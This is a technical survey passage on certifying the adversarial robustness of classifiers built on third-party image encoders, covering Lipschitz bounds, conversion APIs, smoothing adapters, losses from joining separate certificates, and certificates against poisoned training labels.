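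Khan and colleagues' experiments have the same gap, which they acknowledge. During training, they add noise to each picture and penalise the encoder if the embedding moves more than L times as far as the picture. An encoder can stay within this limit for every noisy copy sampled and still exceed it elsewhere, so they call the resulting robustness empirical. On handwritten digits, their best model kept 52.9% accuracy under a strong attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.20, while models without the penalty failed almost entirely.

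A provider can do better than sampling by computing a proven bound from its weights. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) calculates an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant within a chosen region around an input. In one experiment, its mean certified radius was 6.14 times that from a trivial bound. A conversion API could use such a method instead of CROWN. It would compute the bound L(r) for the ball of radius r and check whether L(r) · r is below R_F.

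The provider could also drop the second service and publish one constant for all pictures. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to be certifiable, notes that certification with a known constant takes no more computation than a single pass through the network. But the review adds that the formula alone has little practical use, because only training, not a better estimate of the constant, can move the decision boundary away from the inputs.

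## Encoders trained so that clients can certify

A client can train its head to tolerate changes in the embedding, but only the provider can train the encoder to make those changes smaller. Qu and colleagues do this by penalising weights that can amplify a change to the image. A provider could go further and use layers that can't amplify a change at all. It could also keep its encoder and add small modules that tolerate noise, which helps clients that use randomised smoothing.

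### The spectral-norm penalty

As in a head with hidden layers, each layer of the encoder can stretch a change by at most the spectral norm ‖T‖ₛ of its weight matrix T. The next layer can stretch the result by at most its own norm, so for n layers,

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖T₁‖ₛ · ‖T₂‖ₛ · … · ‖Tₙ‖ₛ · ‖δ‖₂.

The product is an upper bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant. It covers convolutions too, since they are matrix multiplications with many repeated weights.

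Qu and colleagues add the product to the quantity that training minimises:

average pre-training loss + λ · ‖T₁‖ₛ · ‖T₂‖ₛ · … · ‖Tₙ‖ₛ.

The default weight λ is 0.00075. If each of the encoder's five layers had a norm of 4, the product would be 1,024 and the penalty 0.77. With norms of 2, the product would be 32 and the penalty 0.02. The penalty therefore acts strongly on an encoder that can greatly amplify changes in its input and hardly affects one that can't.

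The client benefits only if the encoder keeps different classes far apart relative to the most it can stretch a change in the input. A small product does not ensure this. MoCo, the pre-training method, can compare embeddings by direction alone, so dividing the last layer's weights and offsets by ten would leave its loss unchanged. The product would fall tenfold, but so would every distance between embeddings, including the client's feature radius, so the input radius would stay the same.

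Qu and colleagues show that the penalty achieves this. The table gives the ACR on CIFAR10, measured using the conversion API, for encoders trained on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Pre-training method | Smoothed head | Head certified with CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo (unlabelled pictures) | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| RoCL (unlabelled, adversarial) | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| MoCo with the penalty | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 0.022 | 0.019 |
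| Supervised adversarial training | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| Supervised training with the penalty | 0.172 | 0.174 |

As λ grows, accuracy on unperturbed pictures falls, but certified accuracy declines more slowly with the radius. The ACR, which combines both effects, rises with λ at first and then falls, because an encoder that hardly responds to its input can't separate the classes.

Lowering the Lipschitz bound somewhat may not reduce accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) compares two small CIFAR10 networks that both label about 45% of pictures correctly, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. But 45% is low for CIFAR10, and lowering the bound is likely to reduce accuracy when the network has to do better than that.

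### Why resisting attacks does not give a certificate

RoCL and supervised adversarial training barely raise the ACR, although both are designed for robustness. For each training picture, RoCL searches for a perturbation that causes a large loss, then trains the encoder to give the perturbed picture an embedding similar to those of other versions of the same picture. The search can miss the worst perturbation. *Lipschitz Thinking* explains that adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas a guarantee requires an upper bound.

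Robustness tests often miss perturbations. Khan and colleagues cite a test in which Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on 49 defences. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for eight it was more than 30 percentage points lower.

However, an ACR of 0.024 doesn't prove that RoCL's encoder is fragile. *LiST* (2026) states that certified accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy under known attacks. Adversarial training may raise true robust accuracy without raising certified accuracy, because it does nothing to keep CROWN's bounds tight. For example, an encoder might resist every perturbation of length 0.2 even if CROWN can certify it only up to length 0.02.

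### Layers that cannot stretch a change

With a penalty, the encoder's Lipschitz constant depends on how training turns out. A Lipschitz-constrained network fixes this constant before training, usually at 1, by ensuring that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs.

The usual building block is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. The two-neuron encoder used earlier has one, whose rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have length 1 and are at right angles. A matrix that shrinks some directions would also satisfy the limit, but the differences between classes would shrink with depth. Ten layers that each shrink a difference to 80% of its length leave 11% of it, and the feature radius shrinks accordingly.

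An ordinary training step changes each weight of a matrix separately, so an orthogonal matrix does not stay orthogonal. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes several remedies. One adds a penalty for departing from orthogonality, but the matrix ends up only approximately orthogonal, so its Lipschitz constant may be slightly above 1. Another computes the matrix from free parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result. For a two-by-two matrix, the free parameter can be an angle, which training can change freely, and the formula gives the rotation by that angle.

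*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead moves each matrix directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. An exact move requires a matrix exponential, which takes too long to compute for a large network. Because the steps are small, *LipNeXt* uses only the first few terms of the exponential's series and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the training data.

An image encoder must also combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually with convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its features by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix the features.

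The rotations and shifts in LipNeXt preserve the distance between any two pictures. Between these steps, LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some of the numbers, which can bring two vectors closer together but can't move them further apart. The encoder can therefore map different photographs of a stop sign to the same vector, but it can't put the vectors for a "30" sign and an "80" sign further apart than the photographs themselves.

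Attention, the central operation of transformers, doesn't fit this scheme. It computes scores by multiplying parts of its input by other parts, so doubling the input quadruples the scores, and its sensitivity has no upper limit over all inputs. Replacing the products with distances makes a finite bound possible, but the bound can still be enormous. *CertViT* (2023) gives a Lipschitz bound of about 10¹³ for unconstrained vision transformers with only a million parameters. With that bound, a feature radius of 0.6 certifies an input radius of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is too small to be useful.

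### One published number

If a provider publishes an upper bound L on its encoder's Lipschitz constant, any client can compute R = R_F / L without a conversion API. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) proposed pairing an encoder that has a known bound with a smoothed classifier. The encoder's layers preserve length, so L is 1 and the radius certified for the classifier applies unchanged to the picture.

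With a linear head and L = 1, the mapping company would need one query per photograph. A feature radius of 0.6 would give an input radius of 0.6, with no chance of error. Certifying 1,000 photographs would cost $0.10 at the price assumed earlier. The company could then certify new heads on the stored embeddings without further queries.

The number must cover everything the service does to the picture and the embedding. Many services scale each embedding to length 1 before returning it, which would invalidate the bound. If the encoder produces a vector of length 0.1, scaling it to length 1 also magnifies small changes in its direction tenfold. The provider would have to return the unscaled vector.

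L must also be a true upper bound. Qu and colleagues estimate each layer's norm with ten steps of the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures how much it grows. *Lipschitz Thinking* warns that this method approaches the norm from below. That is good enough for a training penalty, but not for a certificate. If the estimate were 2% too low in each of five layers, every radius would be about 11% too large. Gram iteration avoids this problem by approaching the norm from above.

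A provider could also look for a valid bound smaller than the product. Semidefinite programs can constrain all the layers together, but they become too large for big networks. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) splits the problem into layers and checks each on random low-dimensional subspaces. A condition that holds on some subspaces may not hold on the whole space, so a provider using this method should verify the full bound before publishing it.

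Even with a valid L, the radii depend on the client's margins. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares two networks on the same CIFAR10 picture. An ordinary network's winning label leads by 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 to the picture can erase that lead. A Lipschitz-constrained network has a certified radius of about 0.24, achieved by penalising any training picture whose correct label led by too little. A provider can't do the same for the mapping company's labels because it doesn't know them, but it can train for wide margins between its own classes and hope that the company's classes are separated too.

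### Lipschitz-constrained networks in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, these networks were small and did poorly on large datasets. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presented BRONet, which had the strongest published ImageNet results before LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues compare BRONet with LipNeXt and the earlier LiResNet. Each cell gives accuracy on unperturbed images, then certified accuracy. The LipNeXt results at the two radii come from separately trained networks.

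| Network | Parameters | Radius 0.14 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet, with extra synthetic pictures | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

LipNeXt improves greatly on LiResNet at radius 1. At radius 0.14, its certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of BRONet trained with synthetic pictures, although LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many parameters. LipNeXt and synthetic pictures may combine well. On CIFAR10, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with synthetic pictures, reached 92.7% plain accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.14.

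Larger encoders still reach higher certified accuracy. On 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, though going beyond 64 layers brought no further gain. This agrees with theory cited by *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) that a network needs surplus parameters to learn a function that changes slowly. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that each doubling of the CIFAR10 training set also adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

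Smoothing still certifies far more pictures if the client can pay for the queries. One-step diffusion denoising certified 54.3% of ImageNet pictures at radius 1, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. Much of the gap arises because smoothing can use a more accurate classifier. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) removes that difference by applying both methods to the same Lipschitz-constrained network, which labels every pixel of a picture. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to do better than the one-pass certificate, which made smoothing about 2,000 times slower.

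Progress with transformers has been much slower. Newhouse and colleagues trained language models with 145 million parameters while enforcing a Lipschitz bound throughout. With a bound below 10, the model predicted 21.2% of the text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The constrained model seems much steadier than its bound would imply, since its largest internal value on a test batch was 160, while the ordinary model's was 148,480. But to get a certified radius, a client can only divide by the proven bound.

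Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt to classify and left training on large collections of captioned pictures, the usual basis for a general-purpose encoder, to future work. That is the most important experiment for an embedding service, and it is still missing. Qu and colleagues showed that a certifiable encoder can serve tasks it wasn't trained for, but theirs had only half a million parameters.

### Training for noise instead

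A provider can help clients who use randomized smoothing without redesigning its encoder, by adding adapters like those of Deng and colleagues. The provider can train these adapters because it has the encoder's weights. An adapter adds fewer than half a million parameters to a transformer with 304 million.

Each adapter suits one noise level. Deng and colleagues measured accuracy on noisy ImageNet pictures with a smaller transformer:

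| Adapter | Tested at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained at σ = 0.25 | 75.8% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| trained at σ = 0.5 | 55.7% | 65.5% | 0.2% |
| trained at σ = 1 | 29.1% | 28.8% | 46.0% |
| all three combined | 73.3% | 62.8% | 41.7% |

A service could let the client state its σ and switch on the matching adapter. The combined version doesn't need that setting, but it scores two to four points lower.

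Deng and colleagues report even better results on CIFAR10, but these are hard to compare with others. Their transformer has a certified accuracy of 92.8% at radius 1, while the next best method reaches 37.7%. Transformers of this type usually take pictures 224 pixels wide, seven times the width of a CIFAR10 picture. If Deng and colleagues added the noise after enlarging the pictures, a radius of 1 would correspond to only about 0.14 at the original size. That would also explain how the adapter could label 96.8% of pictures correctly at σ = 1.

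Deng and colleagues also trained the adapters with labels from the same task they tested them on. A provider with many clients needs an objective that doesn't use labels, such as the one Xia and colleagues use for their booster. The provider has the weights it needs to train both parts of the booster. As with adapters, each noise level needs its own module. Clients would still send thousands of noisy copies per certificate, but more of the votes would agree.

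### The provider's choice

Adapters don't affect other customers, because the provider can leave them off for ordinary queries. A penalty or a Lipschitz constraint changes the encoder itself. The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt labels 57.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while the unconstrained transformer that Carlini and colleagues used for denoised smoothing labels 88.6% correctly. The gap is large, though the constraint is not the only difference between the two models. A customer that uses embeddings to search a photo archive would have to accept the lower accuracy even though it doesn't need a certificate. The provider must also decide which radius to train for, since training LipNeXt for radius 1 instead of 0.14 lowers plain accuracy by another 16 points.

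A provider is therefore unlikely to replace its main encoder, but it could sell a certifiable one alongside it, much as Cohere already sells two tiers. Computation is a modest obstacle at ImageNet scale, where the largest LipNeXt completes one pass through the training data in the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on a machine with eight H100 processors. Training on a commercial image collection would take far longer, and few clients have asked for a certifiable encoder.

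The mapping company could use both encoders, each with its own head, and issue a label only if the certifiable encoder's head proved a radius of at least 0.25 and the ordinary encoder's head gave the same label. An attacker limited to changes below 0.25 could still force a refusal, but any label the company issued would be the one the certifiable encoder's head gives the clean photograph. The company should not fall back on the ordinary encoder when the proof fails, because an attacker could change a photograph just enough to lose its certificate and would then only need to fool the unprotected classifier.

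## What is lost when separate guarantees are joined

When a provider certifies its encoder and a client certifies its head, the composition lemma ensures that the joined certificate is valid. However, the joined radius can be as much as 100 times smaller than the radius that one proof for the whole classifier would give, even if both parties calculate their halves exactly.

### A distance without a direction

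Take a picture with two pixel values and an encoder that multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 0.1:

f(x) = (10x₁, 0.1x₂).

The head uses only the second feature, and the label changes once that feature has moved by 1. The feature radius is therefore exactly 1. The encoder's Lipschitz constant is exactly 10, so the joined input radius is 1 / 10 = 0.1.

The true radius is 10, because an attacker must change x₂ by 10 to move the second feature by 1. Changing x₁ moves the embedding far but does not affect the label.

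A perfect conversion API would also return 0.1, since a change of 0.1 in x₁ really does move the embedding by 1. The loss occurs because the client sends the provider only a distance, so the provider has to treat movement in every direction as equally dangerous. For a linear encoder with matrix A and a head with a single flat boundary at right angles to the unit vector u, the two radii are

joined: R_F / ‖A‖ₛ and true: R_F / ‖Aᵀu‖₂.

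They are equal only if the head depends on the direction that the encoder stretches most.

The client could avoid this loss by sending the provider more than a distance. With a linear head, it could send the predicted label's lead over each other label and the corresponding weight differences. The provider could then certify the whole classifier, but it would also learn the head. Alternatively, the provider could return a separate limit for each feature, which would reveal more about the encoder. In the example, the limits would be 10r and 0.1r, and the client could calculate that the label is safe up to r = 10.

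Smoothing through the ordinary API avoids the problem because it treats encoder and head as one function. At σ = 0.5, 100,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of 1.91 here, 19 times the joined radius.

### A box around the embedding

The conversion method of Qu and colleagues adds a second loss. It bounds how far each feature can move separately, then combines the bounds as if all the features could reach them at once.

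Suppose an encoder computes 256 features, each a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the 256 weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A perturbation of length r can move any one feature by r if it points along that feature's weight vector. CROWN finds this limit exactly, as Qu and colleagues prove for any encoder with a single linear layer. Combining the 256 limits gives

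B(r) = √(256 · r²) = 16r.

A perturbation of length r can move the embedding by at most r, because a perturbation along the first weight vector leaves the other 255 features unchanged. The returned radius is therefore a sixteenth of what it should be, even though each individual limit is exact.

The encoder that Qu and colleagues tested returns 256 features. With 1,024 features the factor could be 32, and with 3,072 it could be 55. The loss is smaller if the features tend to move together. If all 256 were copies of one feature, they would reach their limits at the same time and the formula would be exact.

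A Lipschitz constant avoids this loss, since the constant here is 1, but it still ignores direction. If 255 features respond with a factor of 10 and the head uses only the remaining one, which responds with a factor of 0.1, the true radius at a margin of 1 is 10. The Lipschitz constant gives 0.1, and the box, which has both losses, gives 0.006.

### One constant for every picture

A third loss arises when the provider publishes a single constant, which has to cover the places where the encoder is most sensitive. Consider an encoder with one input and one output:

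f(x) = x + 19 · max(0, x − 3).

The function's slope is 1 below x = 3 and 20 above. For an input at x = 0 with a feature radius of 0.6, the Lipschitz constant of 20 gives an input radius of 0.6 / 20 = 0.03. The true radius is 0.6, because the slope is 1 everywhere within that distance of the input. CROWN would find this radius, since its bounds for this input show that the second term stays at zero.

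A layer's Lipschitz constant gives the most it can stretch a change in its input, but not the direction in which it does so. Multiplying the constants of a deep encoder's layers therefore loses this information at every layer. Suppose one layer multiplies two numbers by 10 and 0.1, and the next by 0.1 and 10. Together they return the original numbers, so their joint constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 10 × 10 = 100. With five such pairs, the product is 10 billion. Orthogonal layers avoid this because they stretch no direction more than another.

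### The measured gap to full access

Qu and colleagues compared their joined certificates with those of a client that has the encoder's weights. The table gives average certified radii for an encoder trained on Tiny-ImageNet with their penalty.

| Task | CROWN, full access | CROWN, joined | Smoothing, full access | Smoothing, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.157 | 0.138 | 0.188 | 0.171 |
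| House numbers | 0.286 | 0.258 | 0.302 | 0.275 |
| STL10 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 0.151 | 0.143 |

Joining the two halves reduces the radius by between 5% and 12%, far less than one would expect from the examples above. The CROWN columns are the better measure of this loss, because the gap under smoothing also includes the benefit of retraining the encoder on noisy pictures, which the client with full access can do.

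The gap may not be as small for commercial encoders. This encoder has only five layers with weights, and Qu and colleagues trained it for certification. Their penalty discourages large stretch factors, which probably leaves less difference between the direction the encoder stretches most and the directions that matter to the head. All three losses could be greater in a larger encoder trained without the penalty.

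The figures for full access are also lower than they could be, because they are only what one method, CROWN, can prove. Qu and colleagues' version of CROWN loses some radius by bounding each label's score separately. They describe the figures as the upper bound on what a client can achieve, but a stronger verifier would raise the 0.157 and might widen the gap.

The loss is probably much greater without special training. Qu and colleagues don't report full-access results for the ordinary MoCo encoder, but the joined certificates for that encoder were far weaker than those from plain smoothing. Joining may not explain the whole difference, because the two methods certify different classifiers.

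### How much robustness a linear head inherits

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* gives a bound that applies to any task a client might choose. The bound starts from the encoder's adversarial sensitivity, which is the furthest a permitted perturbation can move each picture's embedding, averaged over all the pictures.

If an embedding moves by m, the score for label k changes by at most ‖w_k‖₂ · m, where w_k is that label's list of weights. The cross-entropy loss changes by at most twice the largest change in any score. Averaging over the pictures gives

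average rise in loss under attack ≤ 2 · (largest ‖w_k‖₂) · (sensitivity score).

In one test, the encoder was adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the head classified CIFAR-10 pictures. The largest weight length was 4.4 and the sensitivity score was 0.98, so the loss could rise by up to 8.6. An attack raised it by 0.74, about a twelfth of that limit.

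Penalising large weights reduced the largest length to 2.1 and the rise in loss to 0.46. But a smaller rise in loss doesn't necessarily mean a larger certificate, because halving all of a head's weights and offsets halves the bound and leaves every feature radius unchanged.

For labels, the paper proves the linear case of the composition lemma, which states that the label stays the same if no permitted perturbation moves the embedding as far as the feature radius. The table shows how many pictures meet this criterion. Both encoders had adversarial training. Intel Image contains photographs of scenery, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

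| Encoder's training pictures | Client's task | Sensitivity score | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Meet the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

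Every picture that met the criterion withstood the attack, but so did many others. In the first row, 42.2% of pictures withstood the attack and 13.4% met the criterion. The experiment measured the embedding's movement with an attack on each picture, so it used neither boxes nor a global constant. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the direction of the movement, although a stronger attack might also have lowered the 42.2%. The 13.4% are not certified either, because an attack may miss the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest. Fewer pictures would meet the criterion with proven limits on the movement.

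The ImageNet encoder had a sensitivity score of 1.27 on ImageNet, but 12 times that on CIFAR10 and 42 times that on Fashion-MNIST. The paper attributes the increase to the difference between the encoder's training pictures and the client's much smaller ones, which had to be enlarged. A provider's robustness figures for its own test pictures are therefore a poor guide to robustness on traffic signs. The provider could instead measure the sensitivity on the mapping company's unlabelled photographs before the company trains a head.

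Theory gives some reason to expect adversarial training to help with new tasks. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) studies a simplified model in which every input is a noisy mixture of a few hidden features. Under certain conditions, adversarial training produces an encoder whose neurons each respond to a single feature, and a head trained on top of it with clean data is then robust too. Ordinary training can reach its lowest possible loss with an encoder that does not provide this robustness.

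### A data producer and a data consumer

Fairness researchers had built certificates from two separate parts before Qu and colleagues proposed their API. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) describes a data producer that transforms personal data, a data user that makes decisions from the transformed data, and a regulator that receives the producer's fairness guarantees.

In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) use this arrangement with the aim of proving, for a given person, that everyone similar to them gets the same decision. The regulator defines when two people count as similar, for example if they differ only in race and slightly in numerical attributes such as income.

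1. The producer computes the person's embedding z and the smallest ε such that, for every similar person, no number in the embedding differs from z by more than ε. A mixed-integer linear program, an exact but potentially slow form of optimisation, finds this value.
2. The producer sends z and ε to the consumer.
3. The consumer proves that its classifier gives the same label everywhere in the box of half-width ε around z.

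Here the provider sends the distance to the consumer, whereas in the conversion API the consumer sends it to the provider. The consumer reveals nothing about its classifier, can reuse the same ε for any number of tasks, and doesn't need to know the rule for similarity.

As before, the box contains embeddings that belong to no similar person, and its width is the same for every feature, including those that hardly change. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that they can therefore certify fewer people than their classifier treats fairly.

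Training the encoder for the purpose makes up for much of this. These are their results for the rule that combines both kinds of difference:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary encoder | Accuracy, trained for fairness | Certified, ordinary encoder | Certified, trained for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.3% | 81.3% | 47.5% | 97.6% |
| Health | 80.7% | 80.7% | 24.7% | 97.3% |
| Crime | 84.4% | 81.5% | 6.2% | 63.3% |
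| German | 76.0% | 70.0% | 68.0% | 95.5% |
| Law School | 84.4% | 84.5% | 11.6% | 28.9% |

Results were worst on the Law School data, which Ruoss and colleagues attribute to the low weight they gave to fairness in training. On the Health data, consumers could also certify 86.1% to 98.4% of people on five tasks that the producer had not trained the encoder for. The networks have at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons, so an exact calculation takes about a second or less.

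*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to photographs of faces. It uses a generative model that varies one attribute, such as skin tone, by moving along a line in its internal space. The producer uses center smoothing to bound how far the embedding can move as the attribute varies, and the consumer certifies its classifier by adding noise to the embedding. The certificate holds if the consumer's certified radius exceeds the producer's bound.

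The share of certified faces rose from 0.6% to 98.0% for smile detection with skin tone as the protected attribute, while accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.9%. When skin tone, age and blond hair could all vary, the certified share rose from 0% to 86.5%. These figures are averages over five training runs, measured on 312 test pictures.

Center smoothing works better here than for arbitrary changes to an image, because the noise varies only one to three attributes and the producer has trained the encoder to ignore exactly those. The results show that two separate certificates can work well together when both parties know in advance which changes matter, but not that an encoder can be as stable when all 150,528 values in a photograph can change independently.

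### Pictures of another size

Resizing adds another stage before the encoder. When Qu and colleagues tested resizing on CIFAR10, CROWN gave an average certified radius of 0.082 for images 16 pixels wide, 0.138 for images 32 pixels wide (the encoder's own width) and 0.303 for images 64 pixels wide.

When bilinear resizing halves a picture's width and height, each new pixel value is the average of four old ones. If the four change by a, b, c and d, the new value changes by (a + b + c + d) / 4, which is at most half the ℓ2 length of (a, b, c, d). Resizing therefore at least halves the length of any perturbation, so the certified radius doubles. Treating the resizing as a separate stage loses nothing here, because the attacker can reach this bound for any perturbation of the small picture by changing the four old values behind each new one equally.

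The measured increase from 32 to 64 pixels was a factor of 2.2, slightly more than double. The excess over double may come from the pictures, which probably look smoother after being enlarged and shrunk.

Doubling a picture's width and height can double the length of a perturbation, so dividing by the resizing step's Lipschitz constant would halve the certified radius. But a 16-pixel picture has only 768 values, so resizing cannot produce most perturbations of the enlarged picture's 3,072 values. Qu and colleagues treated the resizing as the encoder's first layer, which let CROWN take this into account. The average radius at 16 pixels was 59% of the radius at 32.

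The certified radius depends on how the software resizes the photograph. Suppose the mapping company wants certificates for photographs 896 pixels wide, four times the encoder's width. The radius grows fourfold if the software averages all 16 old values for each new one. Plain bilinear resizing uses only the middle four, so an attacker can leave the other 12 alone, and the radius only doubles.

### Adding the error probabilities

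Joined certificates can also combine the risks of error. If the producer's bound is wrong with probability at most α₁ and the consumer's radius with probability at most α₂, the joined certificate can be wrong only if at least one of them is. The chance of that is at most

α₁ + α₂.

The probability that at least one of two guarantees fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, α₁ + α₂. This union bound holds even if the two errors tend to occur together, so Peychev and colleagues state a confidence of 1 − α₁ − α₂. A conversion with CROWN leaves the client's α unchanged because the calculation is deterministic and adds no failure probability.

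A single stage may already contain several estimates. Center smoothing, for example, uses one estimate to find the centre and another to bound how far it can move. Kumar and Goldstein allow an error probability of 0.005 for each, or 0.01 in total.

Using α = 0.0005 for each of two smoothed stages reduces the radius very little, as with joint confidence over many pictures. At σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, a stage's largest possible radius falls from 1.91 to 1.89.

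*GenOS* (2026) uses the same rule for AI systems that write code. Two neighbouring certificates can be joined if they use the same definition of equivalent behaviour where they meet. Their error probabilities then add up, as do their bounds on how far each stage may depart from equivalence.

Adding failure rates works less well for the reliability of the stages, because ordinary failures are much more common than statistical errors. If each of four stages succeeds 75% of the time, their failure rates add up to 100%, so the guaranteed rate at which all four succeed is zero. All four would succeed about 32% of the time if their failures were independent.

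Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the independence assumption in 18,000 runs in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the runs in which either did, so a second agent of this kind provides little backup. If each agent failed in 10% of runs, independent failures would coincide in 1%, but the measured overlap implies about 9.5%.

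One solution is to measure how often the stages succeed or fail together. A linear program then finds the lowest reliability possible under any pattern of dependence that fits the measurements. For one four-stage system, the guaranteed reliability was 24.6% with ten measured quantities and 41.2% with fourteen. The guarantee covers average performance on tasks like those in the test, so it does not protect against an attacker who chooses the input.

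### Longer pipelines in 2026

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, extends the division of a feature radius by a Lipschitz constant to any number of stages. Let mᵢ be the change that stage i can tolerate in its input, and gⱼ the largest factor by which stage j can magnify a change. The whole pipeline then tolerates a change of

min over i of mᵢ / (g₁ · g₂ · … · gᵢ₋₁).

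Suppose three stages tolerate changes of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the first two magnify changes by factors of 3 and 4. At the pipeline's input, these limits become 0.9, 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 and 0.6 / 12 = 0.05, so the pipeline tolerates a change of 0.05. Each extra stage adds another factor to the product, which can lose more information about the direction of the change.

Koomullil has used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the proof for two stages, but has so far only written the specification for longer chains. The certificate for text embeddings covers only the rewordings that the user lists in advance.

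A later stage can also correct errors from an earlier one. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, feed the outputs of several neural networks into a model that contains rules such as "every cat is an animal". An attacker who makes one network detect a cat must also fool the network that detects animals, or the rule will lower the probability of "cat".

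Yang and colleagues first bound how far each network's output can move, then how far the final answer can move within those bounds. For general rule systems, the second step is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical problem, which can take impractically long, but they found practical methods for some common types of rule system. On pictures of primates, their system's certified robustness was above 50% even when an attacker could alter the inputs of half the networks by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. The separate bounds still form a box, because they allow every attacked network to reach its worst output at the same time.

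Work on locating objects in photographs suggests that a joint check can recover some of what is lost. A neural network marks keypoints on an object, such as an aircraft, and a geometric calculation turns them into the object's position and orientation. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) starts from the accuracy the user needs, calculates how much error each keypoint may have, and then checks whether the network stays within those limits. A client similarly calculates its feature radius before requesting an input radius.

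*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) replaces the separate limits with one condition on all the keypoints together. Its solver searches for a possible network output that breaks this condition, and if none exists, the system is certified. The method certified pictures under strict error limits for which separate checks failed. The guarantee covers mixtures of a chosen set of altered pictures, which make up a much smaller set than all the pictures within an ℓ2 radius.

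## Certificates against poisoned training examples

In the attacks considered so far, the attacker changes the photograph that the client wants to classify but can't change the client's training examples. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead changes some of the labelled examples from which the client builds its head, and doesn't alter the photograph to be classified. The mapping company would face this problem if it let drivers label signs instead of paying its own staff to do it, because anyone could then upload a speed limit sign labelled "stop".

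Checking labels by hand does not catch every poisoned training example. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) describes an attack that slightly changes a correctly labelled picture so that the encoder gives it almost the same embedding as a test picture from another class. A person checking the changed picture sees an ordinary image with the right label, but a head trained on it is likely to misclassify the test picture.

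A poisoning certificate for a test picture proves that its predicted label stays the same however the attacker alters up to T training examples. The largest such T is the certified poisoning size. Unlike an input radius, which is a distance, this size is a number of examples, and the attacker may replace each one with a completely different picture. Certified accuracy at T is the share of test pictures that the client labels correctly and can certify for at least T alterations.

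The client computes the certificate from the training set it holds, which the attacker may already have altered. If at most T examples differ from the clean set, a certificate for T guarantees that a classifier trained on the clean set would give the same label. The client has to choose T from what it knows about its data, since the certificate doesn't show how many examples are poisoned.

### Why the proof does not need the encoder

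The provider fixed the encoder before the company collected its data, so the embedding of each training photograph depends on that photograph alone. If the attacker alters T of the company's 5,000 photographs, at most T embeddings change. The company doesn't need to know how far these embeddings can move, because it can assume that the attacker may put them anywhere. This assumption covers every possible encoder.

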